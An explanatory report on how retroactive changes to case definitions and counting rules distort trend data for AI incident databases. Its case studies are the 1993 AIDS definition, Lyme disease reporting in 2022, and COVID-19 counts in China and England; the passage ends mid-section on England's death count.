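# How retroactive changes to harm definitions distort AI incident trend data

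## How a definition shapes a count of incidents

An AI incident is a harmful event in which an AI system plays a part. Examples given by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events, include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a facial recognition match that leads police to arrest an innocent person. Several organisations collect incidents, mostly from news reports, and publish yearly totals. Each total depends both on how much harm AI does and on a written rule about which events to count. The organisations revise their rules from time to time, and some then apply the revised rule to events they filed years earlier. Either step can make harm seem to rise or fall when the actual amount has not changed.

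The AI Incident Database has been open since 2020, and its human editors review reports that contributors send in. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) scans world news automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it has used large language models to sort that news since November 2024. The Stanford AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, charts the totals of both. The *AI Index Report 2026* shows the AI Incident Database's count rising 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Those two totals alone don't show how much of the rise came from more incidents and how much from changes in record-keeping.

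### Terms from disease surveillance

Public health officials dealt with this problem long before anyone counted AI incidents, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them. A surveillance count is the number of cases that a monitoring system recorded in some period. Counts from different places can be added together only if everyone uses the same case definition, meaning the written criteria an event must meet. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues such definitions so that health departments classify cases alike, and warns doctors against using them to diagnose patients. The reason, according to a CDC report on case definitions, is that a physician with more evidence may correctly diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't meet the surveillance definition and is therefore left out of the count.

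AI incident counts likewise leave out real events that don't qualify. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors that a chatbot outage reported by thousands of users is outside the database's scope unless someone documents a consequential harm. Guidance like this goes well beyond the one-sentence definition of an incident, so this report uses the broader term "counting rule" for everything that in practice decides whether and how often an event counts: the definition, any thresholds, the editors' guidance and the software.

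The unit of count is what one entry stands for. If a gang clones a voice and uses it to defraud forty pensioners, that could reasonably be counted as one incident for the whole campaign, one for each victim, or one for each bank transfer the victims made. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that some entries in the AI Incident Database hold hundreds of instances of a harm and others a single one.

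Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held with a chatbot. Dividing harm events by exposure gives the base rate, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether a technology is getting safer. Aviation is the usual model. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* reports an 81-fold fall in air travel deaths per passenger mile since 1970. A raw count of deaths would show a much smaller improvement, because people now fly much more. For most AI harms, nobody outside the companies knows the exposure. Mengesha and colleagues list four problems with raw incident counts, one of which is that they can't distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one.

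### The counting identity

These terms fit together in one line:

recorded count = exposure × harm events per unit of exposure × share of events captured × share of captured events that meet the counting rule

or, in symbols, N = E × h × c × r. The first two factors describe the world. The share captured, c, describes how well news of harm travels from the place where it happens to the database. The last factor, r, is the counting rule at work.

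Mengesha and colleagues describe raw counts as a mixture of exposure, harm per unit of exposure and the propensity to report. In an appendix, they sketch a funnel in which the definition comes last. An event must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report. Only then does the definition determine whether the report is in scope. The identity above combines the first five filters into c and gives the scope test its own factor, because it is the only filter that record-keepers can change overnight by editing a document.

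Epidemiologists do the same multiplication to estimate how many infections lie behind the reported ones. In an illustrative case from Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and the notification system receives 55% of the cases that reach care. The product is about 30%, so each reported case represents roughly 3.4 infections. Gibbons and colleagues add that these shares change over time. In an outbreak year with intensive media coverage, more sick people see a doctor and more doctors order tests. Press interest in chatbots presumably raises c in a similar way. Reporting delay lowers c for the most recent months, since many events from those months have not yet reached the database.

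"Harm event" in the identity's second factor, h, has to mean the same thing throughout, so it should cover everything that any version of the rule might count, including near misses if some version admits them. Otherwise a change of definition alters h and looks like a change in the world. The factors can also influence one another. If contributors hear that a database now accepts a new type of case, they may submit more of those cases, and then c rises along with r.

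The ratio between two years' counts is the product of the ratios of the four factors. If a new rule changes r while exposure, harm per unit of exposure and capture stay the same, the count changes by the same proportion as r.

Autism statistics show how much this can matter in practice. Recorded prevalence in Denmark rose by 400% between 1995 and 2010, and *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* cites an analysis of the national registries by Hansen and colleagues that attributed about 60% of the increase to changed reporting practices alone. In California, King and Bearman reviewed the records of 7,003 people and attributed 26.4% of the growth in the state's autism caseload between 1992 and 2005 to diagnostic change, as *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion* reports. The two percentages measure somewhat different things, so they are not directly comparable.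 These changes did not account for the whole rise in either place, and the remainder was not all new illness, because doctors had also become better at finding cases, an effect that belongs in c.

### An invented example

Suppose a database captures 800 events in each of two years, and nothing in the world changes between those years. Under the old rule, 40% of captured events qualify, or 320 a year. Under a new, wider rule, 55% qualify, or 440 a year. The trend in the published series then depends only on which records the editors apply the new rule to.

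| Records coded under the new rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 320 | none |
| Year 2 only | 320 | 440 | +37.5% |
| Half of year 1, all of year 2 | 380 | 440 | about +16% |
| All of both years | 440 | 440 | none |

The 380 is the sum of 160 entries from the 400 first-year events classified under the old rule and 220 from the 400 classified under the new rule. Someone who saw only the published series could not tell the 37.5% rise or the 16% rise from a real increase. Editors could if they classified the same records under both rules (dual coding), because they would then have counts of both 320 and 440 for the same year.

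A new rule can hide a real change as easily as it can create a false one. If the captured events fall from 800 to 600 in the second year, and the wider rule takes effect at the same time, the count rises from 320 to 330. The chart then shows a 3% rise even though harm fell by a quarter.

### Four kinds of change

According to an OECD handbook on data presentation, real differences between data sets come from the definitions, concepts, units and classifications that statisticians use, and from how they collect and process the data. A slightly finer breakdown of these sources is useful for incident counts.

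The definition of an incident determines which events are counted. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm plausibly could occur (the AI Incident Database calls these "issues"). In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. Counting the hazards as incidents would raise the total by 58%, to 14,530, using the same records.

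Changing a threshold keeps the type of event the same but changes how severe it must be to count. A database might count financial losses above $1,000 one year and above $10,000 the next. Thresholds can also be qualitative. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to include a short-lived injury to someone's reputation but exclude ordinary friction, such as a user's annoyance at a product that failed to answer. Editors must judge where friction ends and harm begins, and their judgement can drift for years without any change to the guide. This drift is probably the hardest kind of change for outsiders to detect.

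Changing the unit of count changes how many entries one event produces. Under the current guide to the AI Incident Database, a whole campaign and a single event within it can each have a record, if each record is useful on its own. One captured event can then yield two entries, so the last factor of the identity is no longer strictly a share, and "entries per captured event" would be a more exact name for it.

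The last kind is a new source or a new classifier, which may leave the written definition unchanged. Adding a source raises c. Replacing the classifier changes r, and if a classifier rejects nearly everything, a small change in its behaviour has a large effect on the total. The OECD monitor's models examine about 1,000 AI-related news events a day, and the methodology gives both 10 and 30 as the average number kept per day. If they keep 10, a replacement that keeps one more of every hundred events examined doubles the count.

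Any of these produces a break in series. *Statistical Data and Metadata Quality Assessment* (Vardaki and Papageorgiou, 2008) uses the term when one year's data are not fully comparable with those of the surrounding years. Breaks are a normal part of keeping statistics and don't imply bad faith. *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* (Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2020) notes that comparability is a reason to keep a survey's methods unchanged for as long as possible, but that a redesign eventually comes anyway. It tends to come sooner with AI, because AI itself has no settled definition. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive" and its rule set as "growing", and the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* calls for a definition that is "precise yet adaptable". This flexibility seems right for the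 field, but it means that a trend covering several years of these data will probably include a break.

### What happens to the old records

When a rule changes, record-keepers have to decide how to treat the events already on file. The simplest option is prospective change, in which the new rule applies only to new records. This creates a step in the series at the date of the change. The step looks alarming on a chart, but if the record-keepers publish the date, readers can easily account for it by comparing only years on the same side.

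Full recoding removes the step by applying the new definition to every old record. One example is the Global Terrorism Database, a collection of more than 200,000 attacks since 1970 that researchers at the University of Maryland build from public sources such as news archives. A private security agency had collected the events of 1970 to 1997 under one definition of terrorism, and a later team collected events from 1998 onwards under another, which required an attack to meet two of three listed criteria. The database's *Data Collection Methodology* explains that, between April and December 2008, seventeen coders checked every incident in the older file against the newer criteria and removed those that did not meet them, some of which were closer to guerrilla warfare than to terrorism. The combined file now uses one definition throughout, but a yearly total from the older file may no longer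 match the total for the same year in the combined one, and a person who sees both figures without knowing the history will think one of them is a mistake.

Partial recoding applies the new rule to some old records and leaves the rest unchanged. It is rarely planned. Atherton and McGregor ask editors of the AI Incident Database to apply its current guide by default to new incidents and to old ones they are actively revising, and to treat any broad clean-up of old records as a separate project with a defined scope. This is sensible for a small team, but it means that an old record meets the new rule only when somebody has a reason to open it. Editors probably have more reason to open records of recent events, where lawsuits and investigations are still under way.

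Two years are too few to show what this does to a trend, so suppose the invented database covers five, with 800 captured events in each. The editors have by now recoded none of the first year's records, a quarter of the second's, half of the third's and three quarters of the fourth's, while the fifth year was coded under the new rule from the start. The yearly counts are 320, 350, 380, 410 and 440. The steady rise of 30 incidents a year comes entirely from the growing share of records coded under the new rule. A prospective change would have produced a sudden jump that readers might question. This gradual rise looks just like the growth people expect in AI harms, and there is no single date at which to mark a break in the series.

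### Missing evidence in old records

Full recoding works for some changes, but coders can only judge an old event on what somebody wrote down at the time. If the new rule depends on a detail that nobody used to record, the event usually does not qualify. The Global Terrorism Database's *Codebook* (2021) reports that staff filled in new variables for the original incidents wherever they could, but some variables concern details that the first collectors never noted. Returning to news sources may not fill such gaps. The files for 1993 went missing before the university received the data, and when researchers tried to rebuild that year from original news sources, they found material for only 15% of the estimated attacks. They left 1993 out so that nobody would mistake the low number for an actual count.

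Suppose the editors of the invented database recode all 800 events of the first year. The 320 that qualified before still qualify, and another 120 should be added under the wider rule. For half of those 120, the old reports lack the necessary detail, so the editors can add only 60. The first year's count is then 380 and the second year's is 440, a false rise of about 16%. Recoding only half the records produced the same false rise, so nobody could tell from the totals alone whether the editors had recoded half the records or had recoded all of them using inadequate reports.

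This also assumes that the editors kept all 800 captured events, including the 480 they rejected under the old rule. If they discarded the rejected reports, they have only 320 records to recode and cannot reach 440, so recoding removes none of the 37.5% jump. Narrowing a definition retroactively is therefore much easier than widening one, since the events to remove are all on file. The terrorism coders of 2008 had the easier task because they were mainly removing incidents from the older file.

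Missing evidence can make earlier counts too high or too low, depending on whether incidents with a blank field are included or excluded. Users of the Global Terrorism Database can filter out incidents that the coder doubted were terrorism, but that field is systematically available only for cases after 1997. The filter therefore removes doubtful cases from recent decades but keeps most of those from the 1970s and 1980s, which makes terrorism appear to have declined more, or grown less, than it did.

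## AIDS in 1993 and Lyme disease in 2022: wider case definitions in the United States

In January 1993, CDC widened its definition of AIDS, and the number of reported cases more than doubled within a year. CDC later estimated that the illnesses that had defined AIDS until then became only about 3% more common. The agency had forecast a jump and published the share of cases that qualified only under the new criteria. It then estimated what the trend would have been without the change. When a new definition of Lyme disease produced another jump in 2022, CDC explained the rise but published no such estimate.

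### The old criteria and their critics

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the CD4 cells the immune system depends on. Under the definition adopted in 1987, a person counted as an AIDS case after developing any of 23 listed conditions, mostly infections and cancers that rarely affect people with working immune systems. CDC had based its first definition, in 1982, largely on illnesses seen in men who had sex with men. By 1992, cases were growing faster among women than among men.

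*The CDC's Case Definition of AIDS* (1992), a background paper from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, describes the resulting complaint. Women with HIV often had severe gynaecological disease, and people with HIV who injected drugs often had bacterial pneumonia or tuberculosis of the lungs. CDC's list included none of these illnesses, so someone could be gravely ill with HIV and still not count as an AIDS case. The omissions mattered because the Social Security Administration almost always awarded disability benefits to people who met CDC's definition, and Congress had tied some federal money for HIV care to the number of reported AIDS cases.

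In November 1991 CDC proposed keeping the 23 conditions and adding one blood test result, a CD4 count below 200 cells per microlitre in a person with HIV. It argued that this would identify severely ill women and drug users better than a longer list of conditions, since some candidates, such as pelvic inflammatory disease, are also common in women without HIV. Critics doubted that poorer patients, who often saw a doctor only in an emergency room, would get the test. After a public comment period and an open meeting, CDC kept the blood test and added pulmonary tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer.

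In *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition*, Castro, Ward and colleagues gave reasons for each addition. They required two episodes of pneumonia within a year because repeated episodes were about 20 times as common in HIV patients with CD4 counts below 200 as in those with higher counts, while single episodes were only about five times as common. For tuberculosis, they cited a study of drug users with positive skin tests in which only those with HIV developed active disease. There was less evidence on cervical cancer. OTA had found just 15 published cases in women with HIV, so Castro and colleagues relied mainly on studies of precancerous changes. They added that listing the cancer would emphasise the need for gynaecological care.

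They also widened the definition because preventive drugs were delaying the listed illnesses. Among gay and bisexual men with AIDS, the share with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, the most common of these illnesses, fell from 62% in 1988 to 46% in 1990. A count under the 1987 definition would therefore have covered a shrinking part of severe HIV disease, even though the definition had not changed.

### Reported cases in 1993

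CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* gives 49,016 cases for 1992 and 103,500 for 1993 among people aged 13 and over, a rise of 111%. CDC had expected about 75%. Of the 1993 cases, 55,432 (54%) qualified only under the new criteria. The blood test alone accounted for 50,061 of those, and cervical cancer for 151. CDC published this split with the total, so the Los Angeles Times could explain the jump in its headline, *1993 AIDS Cases Rose 111%, With Wider Definition* (1994).

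CDC warned against treating the other 48,068 cases as the count under the old definition, which would mean a fall of 2%. *Improving the Representativeness of Behavioral and Clinical Surveillance for Persons with HIV* explains that health departments had fairly complete records of the listed illnesses before 1993 because a case report required one. From 1993 a low CD4 count was enough, so a patient's pneumonia might never be recorded. Follow-up of the new cases could also turn up listed illnesses that doctors would otherwise not have reported. Because the new definition changed what people recorded, filtering the new records by the old criteria is a poor substitute for dual coding.

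The uneven increase in reported cases suggests that testing played a part. Cases among people with haemophilia rose by 189%, the most of any exposure group, although new infections in that group had been rare since 1985. Doctors were already monitoring these patients' blood closely. Cases reported under the new criteria made up 71% of the total in Colorado but only 35% in North Carolina.

Cases rose by 151% among women and 105% among men. More of that gap seems to have come from an epidemic that was already shifting towards women than from the wider definition. By the old criteria alone, women's cases rose by about 10% while men's fell by about 4%. Adding the new criteria multiplied the women's total by 2.3 and the men's by 2.1, so the critics were right that the old definition had missed proportionally more women. The division between the two causes is approximate, given the problem with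 the old-criteria count.

CDC left the definition for children under 13 unchanged, so they look like a natural comparison group. Their reported cases rose by 24%, from 783 to 968, but diagnoses apparently fell. The estimates by year of diagnosis in CDC's *Trends in the HIV and AIDS Epidemic, 1998* (1998) for white, African American and Hispanic children infected by their mothers add up to 894 in 1992 and 852 in 1993. One possible reason for the difference is that health departments were working harder on AIDS reporting in general in 1993, in which case the share captured (c in the identity) rose along with r.

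### Why the surge faded

The wider definition made everyone who already had a low CD4 count eligible at once, and it counted future patients at an earlier stage of the disease.

Suppose that 50,000 people a year reach a CD4 count below 200 and that each develops a listed illness 19 months later. The old rule gives 50,000 cases a year. At any moment, about 79,000 people have fallen below 200 but not yet developed a listed illness. If everyone gets tested, the first year under the new rule has about 129,000 cases, which are those 79,000 people plus the 50,000 who fall below 200 that year. The second year has 50,000 again, because people who have already been counted are not counted again when they fall ill.

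In reality, many people with low counts had never had the test or did not know they had HIV, so the backlog came in more slowly, but it was still large. In the first three months of 1993, CDC received 13% of all the AIDS reports it had received since 1981. Over the whole year, 56% of reported cases had a diagnosis date in an earlier year, compared with 42% in 1992. *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, CDC's update for 1994, shows the decline in its quarterly counts for people aged 13 and over.

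| Quarter of report | 1993 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36,208 | 20,682 |
| Second | 25,548 | 19,566 |
| Third | 25,509 | 21,924 |
| Fourth | 18,411 | 17,502 |

The 1993 column adds up to 105,676, not the 103,500 that CDC first published, because it comes from a later snapshot.

Castro and colleagues had predicted a much smaller effect after the first year. The count fell in 1994, but that year's total for all ages, 80,691, was still about 70% above the 47,572 that the same update gives for 1992. More than half of the adult cases in 1994 still qualified only under the new criteria. The surge was temporary, but comparing 1993 or 1994 with 1992 would have been very misleading.

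### Longer survival without longer lives

Counting patients earlier also makes them appear to live longer with a disease. For example, a man's CD4 count might fall below 200 in January 1993, before he develops *Pneumocystis* pneumonia in August 1994 and dies in August 1996. He would have lived with AIDS for 24 months under the 1987 definition and 43 months under the 1993 definition.

*Differential survival of patients with AIDS* (1994) measured the effect in 3,515 Italian patients who took zidovudine, an early HIV drug. The new definition raised the number of AIDS cases among them by 188%. Median survival was 24 months for patients who met the old definition, whereas 53% of those who met the new one were still alive after 57 months. Both figures come from the same registry, so better treatment cannot explain the difference. Part of it comes from measuring survival from an earlier date, as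 in the invented case. The rest comes from adding healthier people, since patients with low CD4 counts were much more likely to die if they also had a listed illness.

Comparing patients diagnosed before and after January 1993 could therefore make medical care appear to have improved more than it had. One remedy is to apply the 1993 definition retroactively to the earlier patients. *Early prediction of median survival among a large AIDS surveillance cohort*, a study of California's registry, did this and dated each case from the first condition that would have qualified. Survival is then measured from the same starting point in both groups, provided the old files contain CD4 results. A patient who was not tested in 1989 would presumably keep the later starting date, and would seem to have survived for less time than a similar patient with a test on file.

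### How CDC rebuilt the trend

For the yearly trend, CDC instead converted new-style cases into old-style ones. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* explains the method. For people who qualified only on a CD4 count, analysts estimated when each would develop a listed illness. They based these estimates on a separate project that followed HIV patients in care and recorded how long people with a given CD4 count took to fall ill. The median delay for the newly counted group was 19 months, so about half of the people with a qualifying test in March 1993 would enter the adjusted series by October 1994. The analysts added these expected illnesses to the ones doctors had reported and corrected both for reporting delay.

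The result was about 60,000 cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, the 3% rise mentioned above. Even that rise may be too high, because the three newly added illnesses made up 4% of the 1992 estimate and 8% of the 1993 estimate, and CDC lacked the data to work out when those patients would have met the old criteria. Removing them leaves roughly 57,600 cases in 1992 and 57,000 in 1993, a fall of 1%. This overcorrects, since some of them would eventually have met the old criteria, but it suggests that the total was close to flat. Estimated cases fell by 1% among gay and bisexual men and rose by 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact.

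The adjusted series later showed a real downturn. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Incidence* estimated 60,620 cases for 1995 and 56,730 for 1996, the first calendar year without an increase. Deaths among people with AIDS fell by 23% in 1996, which supports the finding because death counts do not depend on a forecast of when someone will fall ill.

That improvement came from combinations of new drugs, which also made the method unusable. The drugs kept people with low CD4 counts well for much longer, so the delays CDC had measured in earlier patients no longer applied. In 1998 CDC ended its trend analysis at 1996 because nobody could say how long a patient on treatment would take to develop a listed illness. This kind of back-casting works only while the relationship between the old and new criteria holds steady.

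### Lyme disease in 2022

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks. It often begins with an expanding red rash and can later affect the heart, joints and nerves. Until 2022, health departments needed clinical information, and usually a positive blood test, to classify a case, so they had to get details from the doctor for each positive result. As infections increased, several of the worst-affected states could not keep up and adopted their own methods, and the national count missed many of their cases.

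The Lyme disease case definition that took effect on January 1, 2022 lets high-incidence jurisdictions report cases on laboratory evidence alone. A jurisdiction is high-incidence if it has recorded at least 10 confirmed cases per 100,000 people for three years. Fifteen states in the Northeast, mid-Atlantic and upper Midwest meet that threshold, as does the District of Columbia. Elsewhere, health departments must still collect clinical information, and the criteria for a "probable" case became stricter.

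In *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*, Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, all at CDC, compared the first year of data under the new definition with the average for 2017–2019, leaving out the two years in which the pandemic disrupted reporting. Cases rose from an average of 37,118 a year to 62,551, a 1.7-fold increase. They concluded that the increase probably reflects the change in method, not a change in disease risk.

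| Jurisdiction | Yearly average, 2017–2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | +3,408% |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | +287% |
| Connecticut | 1,714 | 2,022 | +18% |
| New Hampshire | 1,506 | 1,085 | −28% |
| Pennsylvania | 10,369 | 8,413 | −19% |
| All high-incidence jurisdictions | 34,557 | 59,734 | +73% |
| All low-incidence jurisdictions | 2,561 | 2,817 | +10% |

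The pattern across states fits this explanation well. Massachusetts and New York, which had both departed from the standard method, account for about two thirds of the national increase. Without them, the rise would have been about 25%. The risk from ticks does not differ 35-fold between Massachusetts and neighboring Connecticut. In the low-incidence states, where the criteria tightened, 21 of the 34 that reported recorded fewer cases than before. Their combined total still rose, mainly because of Michigan and Ohio. Those two increases may well be real, since the rule there had become stricter.

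The falls in Pennsylvania and New Hampshire are harder to interpret. The new rule also excludes some patients with an early rash, who may not yet have enough antibodies to test positive but could previously be counted on a doctor's report. States that had received many such reports could lose cases even though the new definition is wider overall, but infections there may also have fallen.

Incidence rose by 11.5% among children aged 5 to 9, but to 2.2 times its earlier level among adults aged 75 to 79. A bad year for ticks would probably not cause such a large difference between age groups. Kugeler and colleagues suggest that doctors test older people more often and that older patients more often have infections that have spread through the body. Some of the positive tests may also reflect old infections, since antibodies can remain in the blood for years. According to Scientific American's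 *Spike in Lyme Disease Cases Reflects More Accurate Surveillance*, CDC thinks such cases are a small fraction of the total.

Lyme disease reports have stayed at the higher level, and CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data* puts the current figure at more than 80,000 cases a year. AIDS reports surged because many people already met the wider definition when it took effect, whereas most Lyme cases are new infections, and each year the laboratory rule captures more of them than the old definition would have. The growth since 2022 does not necessarily reflect a rise in disease either. Newer, more sensitive blood tests had no reporting codes of their own until early 2023, so health departments may have missed some positive results in the first year.

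### The case for changing the definition anyway

Both changes made it harder to compare one year with another, but there were good reasons for both. The 1993 AIDS definition counted people with severe immune damage who might have died without developing a listed illness. It also relied on a test that doctors already used to guide treatment. Even if the 1987 list had been kept, drugs would still have steadily changed what the case counts measured.

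The main benefit of the new Lyme disease definition was that it made places easier to compare. The old figures gave Massachusetts 2.1 cases per 100,000 people and neighbouring Rhode Island 97.6, a difference caused by paperwork. Under the new definition Massachusetts has 71.9. Besides breaking the trend, the change reduced clinical detail. The date when illness began is recorded for 4.8% of the 2022 cases, compared with 68% before. The patient website LymeDisease.org objected, in *Changes to CDC’s Lyme case definition may result in more undercounting*, that the revision left basic flaws in place. The count does remain low. Insurance claims suggest that about 476,000 people a year are treated for Lyme disease, and even the 2022 total was only 13% of that.

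Kugeler and colleagues state that the change rules out robust comparison with earlier data. The change also affects the US Environmental Protection Agency, which tracks Lyme disease because a warming climate should make it more common in some parts of the country. A rise caused by a new definition could easily be mistaken for that effect. According to EPA's *Technical Documentation* (2024), the agency revised every figure in its Lyme indicator in December 2024 to account for the 2022 definition and for changes in surveillance methods over time.

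## COVID-19 in 2020: recounted cases in China and removed deaths in England

CDC took more than a year to settle its 1993 definition of AIDS, whereas Chinese health officials issued seven definitions of a COVID-19 case in seven weeks during the first wave. On one day, a new category added more than 13,000 cases to the national count. Later in 2020, England changed its definition of a COVID-19 death, and the UK's total fell by 5,377 overnight. The Chinese changes made counts from different dates hard to compare, and researchers later tried to correct for this with a model. English officials recalculated their whole series and published a second measure beside it, so readers could check what the new definition had removed.

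### Seven definitions in seven weeks

Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, compared the successive versions of China's national guideline. Hubei, the province around Wuhan, where the outbreak began, had its own rule for two weeks.

| Version | Start date | What a confirmed case required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 15 | A link to Wuhan, signs of viral pneumonia, failed antibiotic treatment and a full genetic sequence of the virus |
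| 2 | January 18 | Antibiotics no longer had to fail, and a PCR test for the virus's genetic material could replace sequencing |
| 3 | January 22 | No change (only the severity categories differed) |
| 4 | January 27 | Links to other affected areas also qualified, and two of three clinical signs were enough |
| 5 | February 4 | In Hubei only, doctors could diagnose patients from symptoms and a chest scan, without a virus test |
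| 6 | February 18 | The separate Hubei category ended |
| 7 | March 3 | Antibody tests also qualified |

The first case definition suited an investigation into where the virus had come from. It missed mild infections and people with no known link to Wuhan. Officials relaxed the criteria as doctors learned more about the disease, so the share of infections that could be counted as cases rose at the same time as the number of infections.

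### The jump of February 12

Version 5 took effect on February 4, but Hubei began adding clinically diagnosed patients to its confirmed total only on February 12. The National Health Commission's *Feb 13* briefing (2020) reported 15,152 new cases in mainland China for that day, of which 13,332 were clinically diagnosed patients in Hubei. The commission's reason was that these patients could now get the same treatment as confirmed cases without waiting for a test. According to HKU School of Public Health's *Revisions in the case definitions in mainland China* (2020), some of these cases dated from the preceding days or weeks. The day's total therefore included a backlog that had become eligible at once, as with AIDS in 1993.

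The World Health Organization (WHO) asked China when these patients had fallen ill and, for consistency, left them out of its own total. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for February 13 shows 1,820 new laboratory-confirmed cases in China, down from 2,484 in the report two days earlier. The official count had risen sharply while new laboratory-confirmed cases, the comparable series, were falling. The next day WHO began listing laboratory-confirmed cases (48,548) and clinically diagnosed cases (15,384) in separate columns.

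Fortune (2020) noted that China removed 1,043 confirmed cases on February 14. All of them seem to have been clinically diagnosed cases, because the clinically diagnosed cases reported over the first two days add up to 16,427, which is 1,043 more than the figure in WHO's separate column for them.

Version 6 soon abolished the category. An infectious disease specialist quoted in China Daily's *Discrepancy in coronavirus case counting due to statistical change* (2020) called the category a temporary measure for a time when hospitals lacked test kits. Hubei then reported 349 new cases for February 19, although Wuhan alone had reported 615. According to the National Health Commission's *Feb 20* briefing (2020), the rest of the province had 13 new cases, but ten cities and prefectures had subtracted 279 previously counted patients who later tested negative. The day's figure therefore mixed new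 cases with corrections to previous days' counts.

Some cities had deleted old cases and others had not, so the recoding was partial. *Hubei health authorities respond to data confusion* (Yang and Liu, 2020) described growing public mistrust of the figures. A provincial health official told reporters that Hubei had stopped the deductions and that cities must recheck the cases they had already removed.

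### Rebuilding the curve under one definition

Tsang and colleagues set out to estimate how the epidemic would have looked if version 5 had applied from the start. They used daily counts of laboratory-confirmed cases from December 2, 2019 to February 20, 2020, arranged by the date when each patient fell ill. Infections in an uncontrolled outbreak tend to grow exponentially, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A wider definition lifts that line without changing its slope. In simplified form, the model is

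ln(cases on day t) = a + g × t + ln(p)

where a sets the starting level, g is the daily growth rate of infections and p is the share of infections detected. Each change of definition moves p to a new value. Anyone who ignores those steps and fits one straight line through the data will get a slope that is too steep.

In the model, g could change after January 23, when Wuhan went into lockdown, with a delay for the incubation period. Each new definition could also affect patients who had fallen ill up to ten days before it took effect, because cases were reported an average of 8.6 days after first symptoms. The model used separate growth rates for Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of China, but assumed that a change of definition had the same effect everywhere.

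The share of infections detected rose an estimated 7.1-fold from version 1 to version 2, 2.8-fold from version 2 to version 4, and 4.2-fold from version 4 to version 5. Together, these estimates imply that an infection was more than 80 times as likely to be counted under version 5 as under version 1. Adjusting for these changes roughly halved the estimated growth rate before the lockdown.

| Before January 23 | Wuhan | Rest of Hubei | Rest of China |
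|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate, unadjusted | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Daily growth rate, adjusted | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doubling time, unadjusted | 4.5 days | 3.9 days | 3.6 days |
| Doubling time, adjusted | 8.7 days | 7.0 days | 7.0 days |

An epidemic that doubles every four days grows 128-fold in four weeks, compared with 16-fold for one that doubles every seven days, which is a large difference for anyone planning hospital beds. The estimated average number of people each patient infected at the start of the outbreak also fell, from 2.8–3.5 to 1.8–2.0.

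The same model estimates that China would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by February 20 if version 5 had been in force throughout and there had been enough tests, compared with the 55,508 in the data. The estimate has a wide 95% credible interval of 161,000 to 359,000.

### Definitions or tests?

There were not enough tests at first. Wuhan could initially process 200 samples a day, and by February 3 it could process 4,196, according to Xinhua's *Virus-hit Wuhan speeds up diagnosis, treatment of patients* (2020). By February 22, the city's laboratories were testing an average of 14,000 samples a day and had cleared their backlog, China Daily (2020) reported. Testing capacity and the case definition expanded over much the same weeks, so a model that uses only the resulting case counts can't separate their effects. In terms of the counting identity, the multipliers mix changes in r with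 changes in c.

This is clearest for version 5. It mainly added a clinically diagnosed category, but Tsang and colleagues modelled only laboratory-confirmed cases. Their data came from the WHO-China Joint Mission (2020), which counted 55,924 such cases by February 20 out of 75,465 reported in all. The jump in reported cases on February 12 is therefore not in the series and cannot explain the 4.2-fold increase. Tsang and colleagues suggest that the new category freed tests for people outside hospital. That may well be true in Hubei, but the category didn't exist elsewhere, and the model applies the same multiplier to the whole country. More testing probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

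Mixing the effects of wider definitions and extra tests matters much less for the growth rate than for the total. Both make an epidemic seem to grow faster than it does, so a correction should remove both. But the 232,000 is an estimate of what a fully equipped health system would have counted, and officials could not have reached it by applying version 5 to old medical records. The model estimates that about 11,000 infected people in Wuhan had developed symptoms by January 1, while the records contain 114. Doctors did not take the samples that first yielded the virus's genome until December 30, so nobody could have tested most of those people while they were ill.

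Other researchers disagree about how much the early definitions mattered. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that China detected 3.5% of cases before January 19 and 36.6% afterwards, a tenfold rise at about the time version 2 took effect. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* treats only the Hubei change as important, because the dates of the other versions did not coincide with abrupt changes in daily counts. The absence of abrupt changes is weak evidence against an effect, because a sevenfold rise in detection spread over ten days adds about 0.2 to the daily growth rate, which on a chart looks like a fast epidemic rather than a sudden jump.

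### England's open-ended death count

From April 2020, Public Health England counted the death of anyone who had ever tested positive for the virus, whatever the cause. Officials used this rule because it required no judgement about the cause of death and because they wanted to be sure not to underestimate the toll, according to *Behind the headlines* (2020), on the blog of the agency's successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA).

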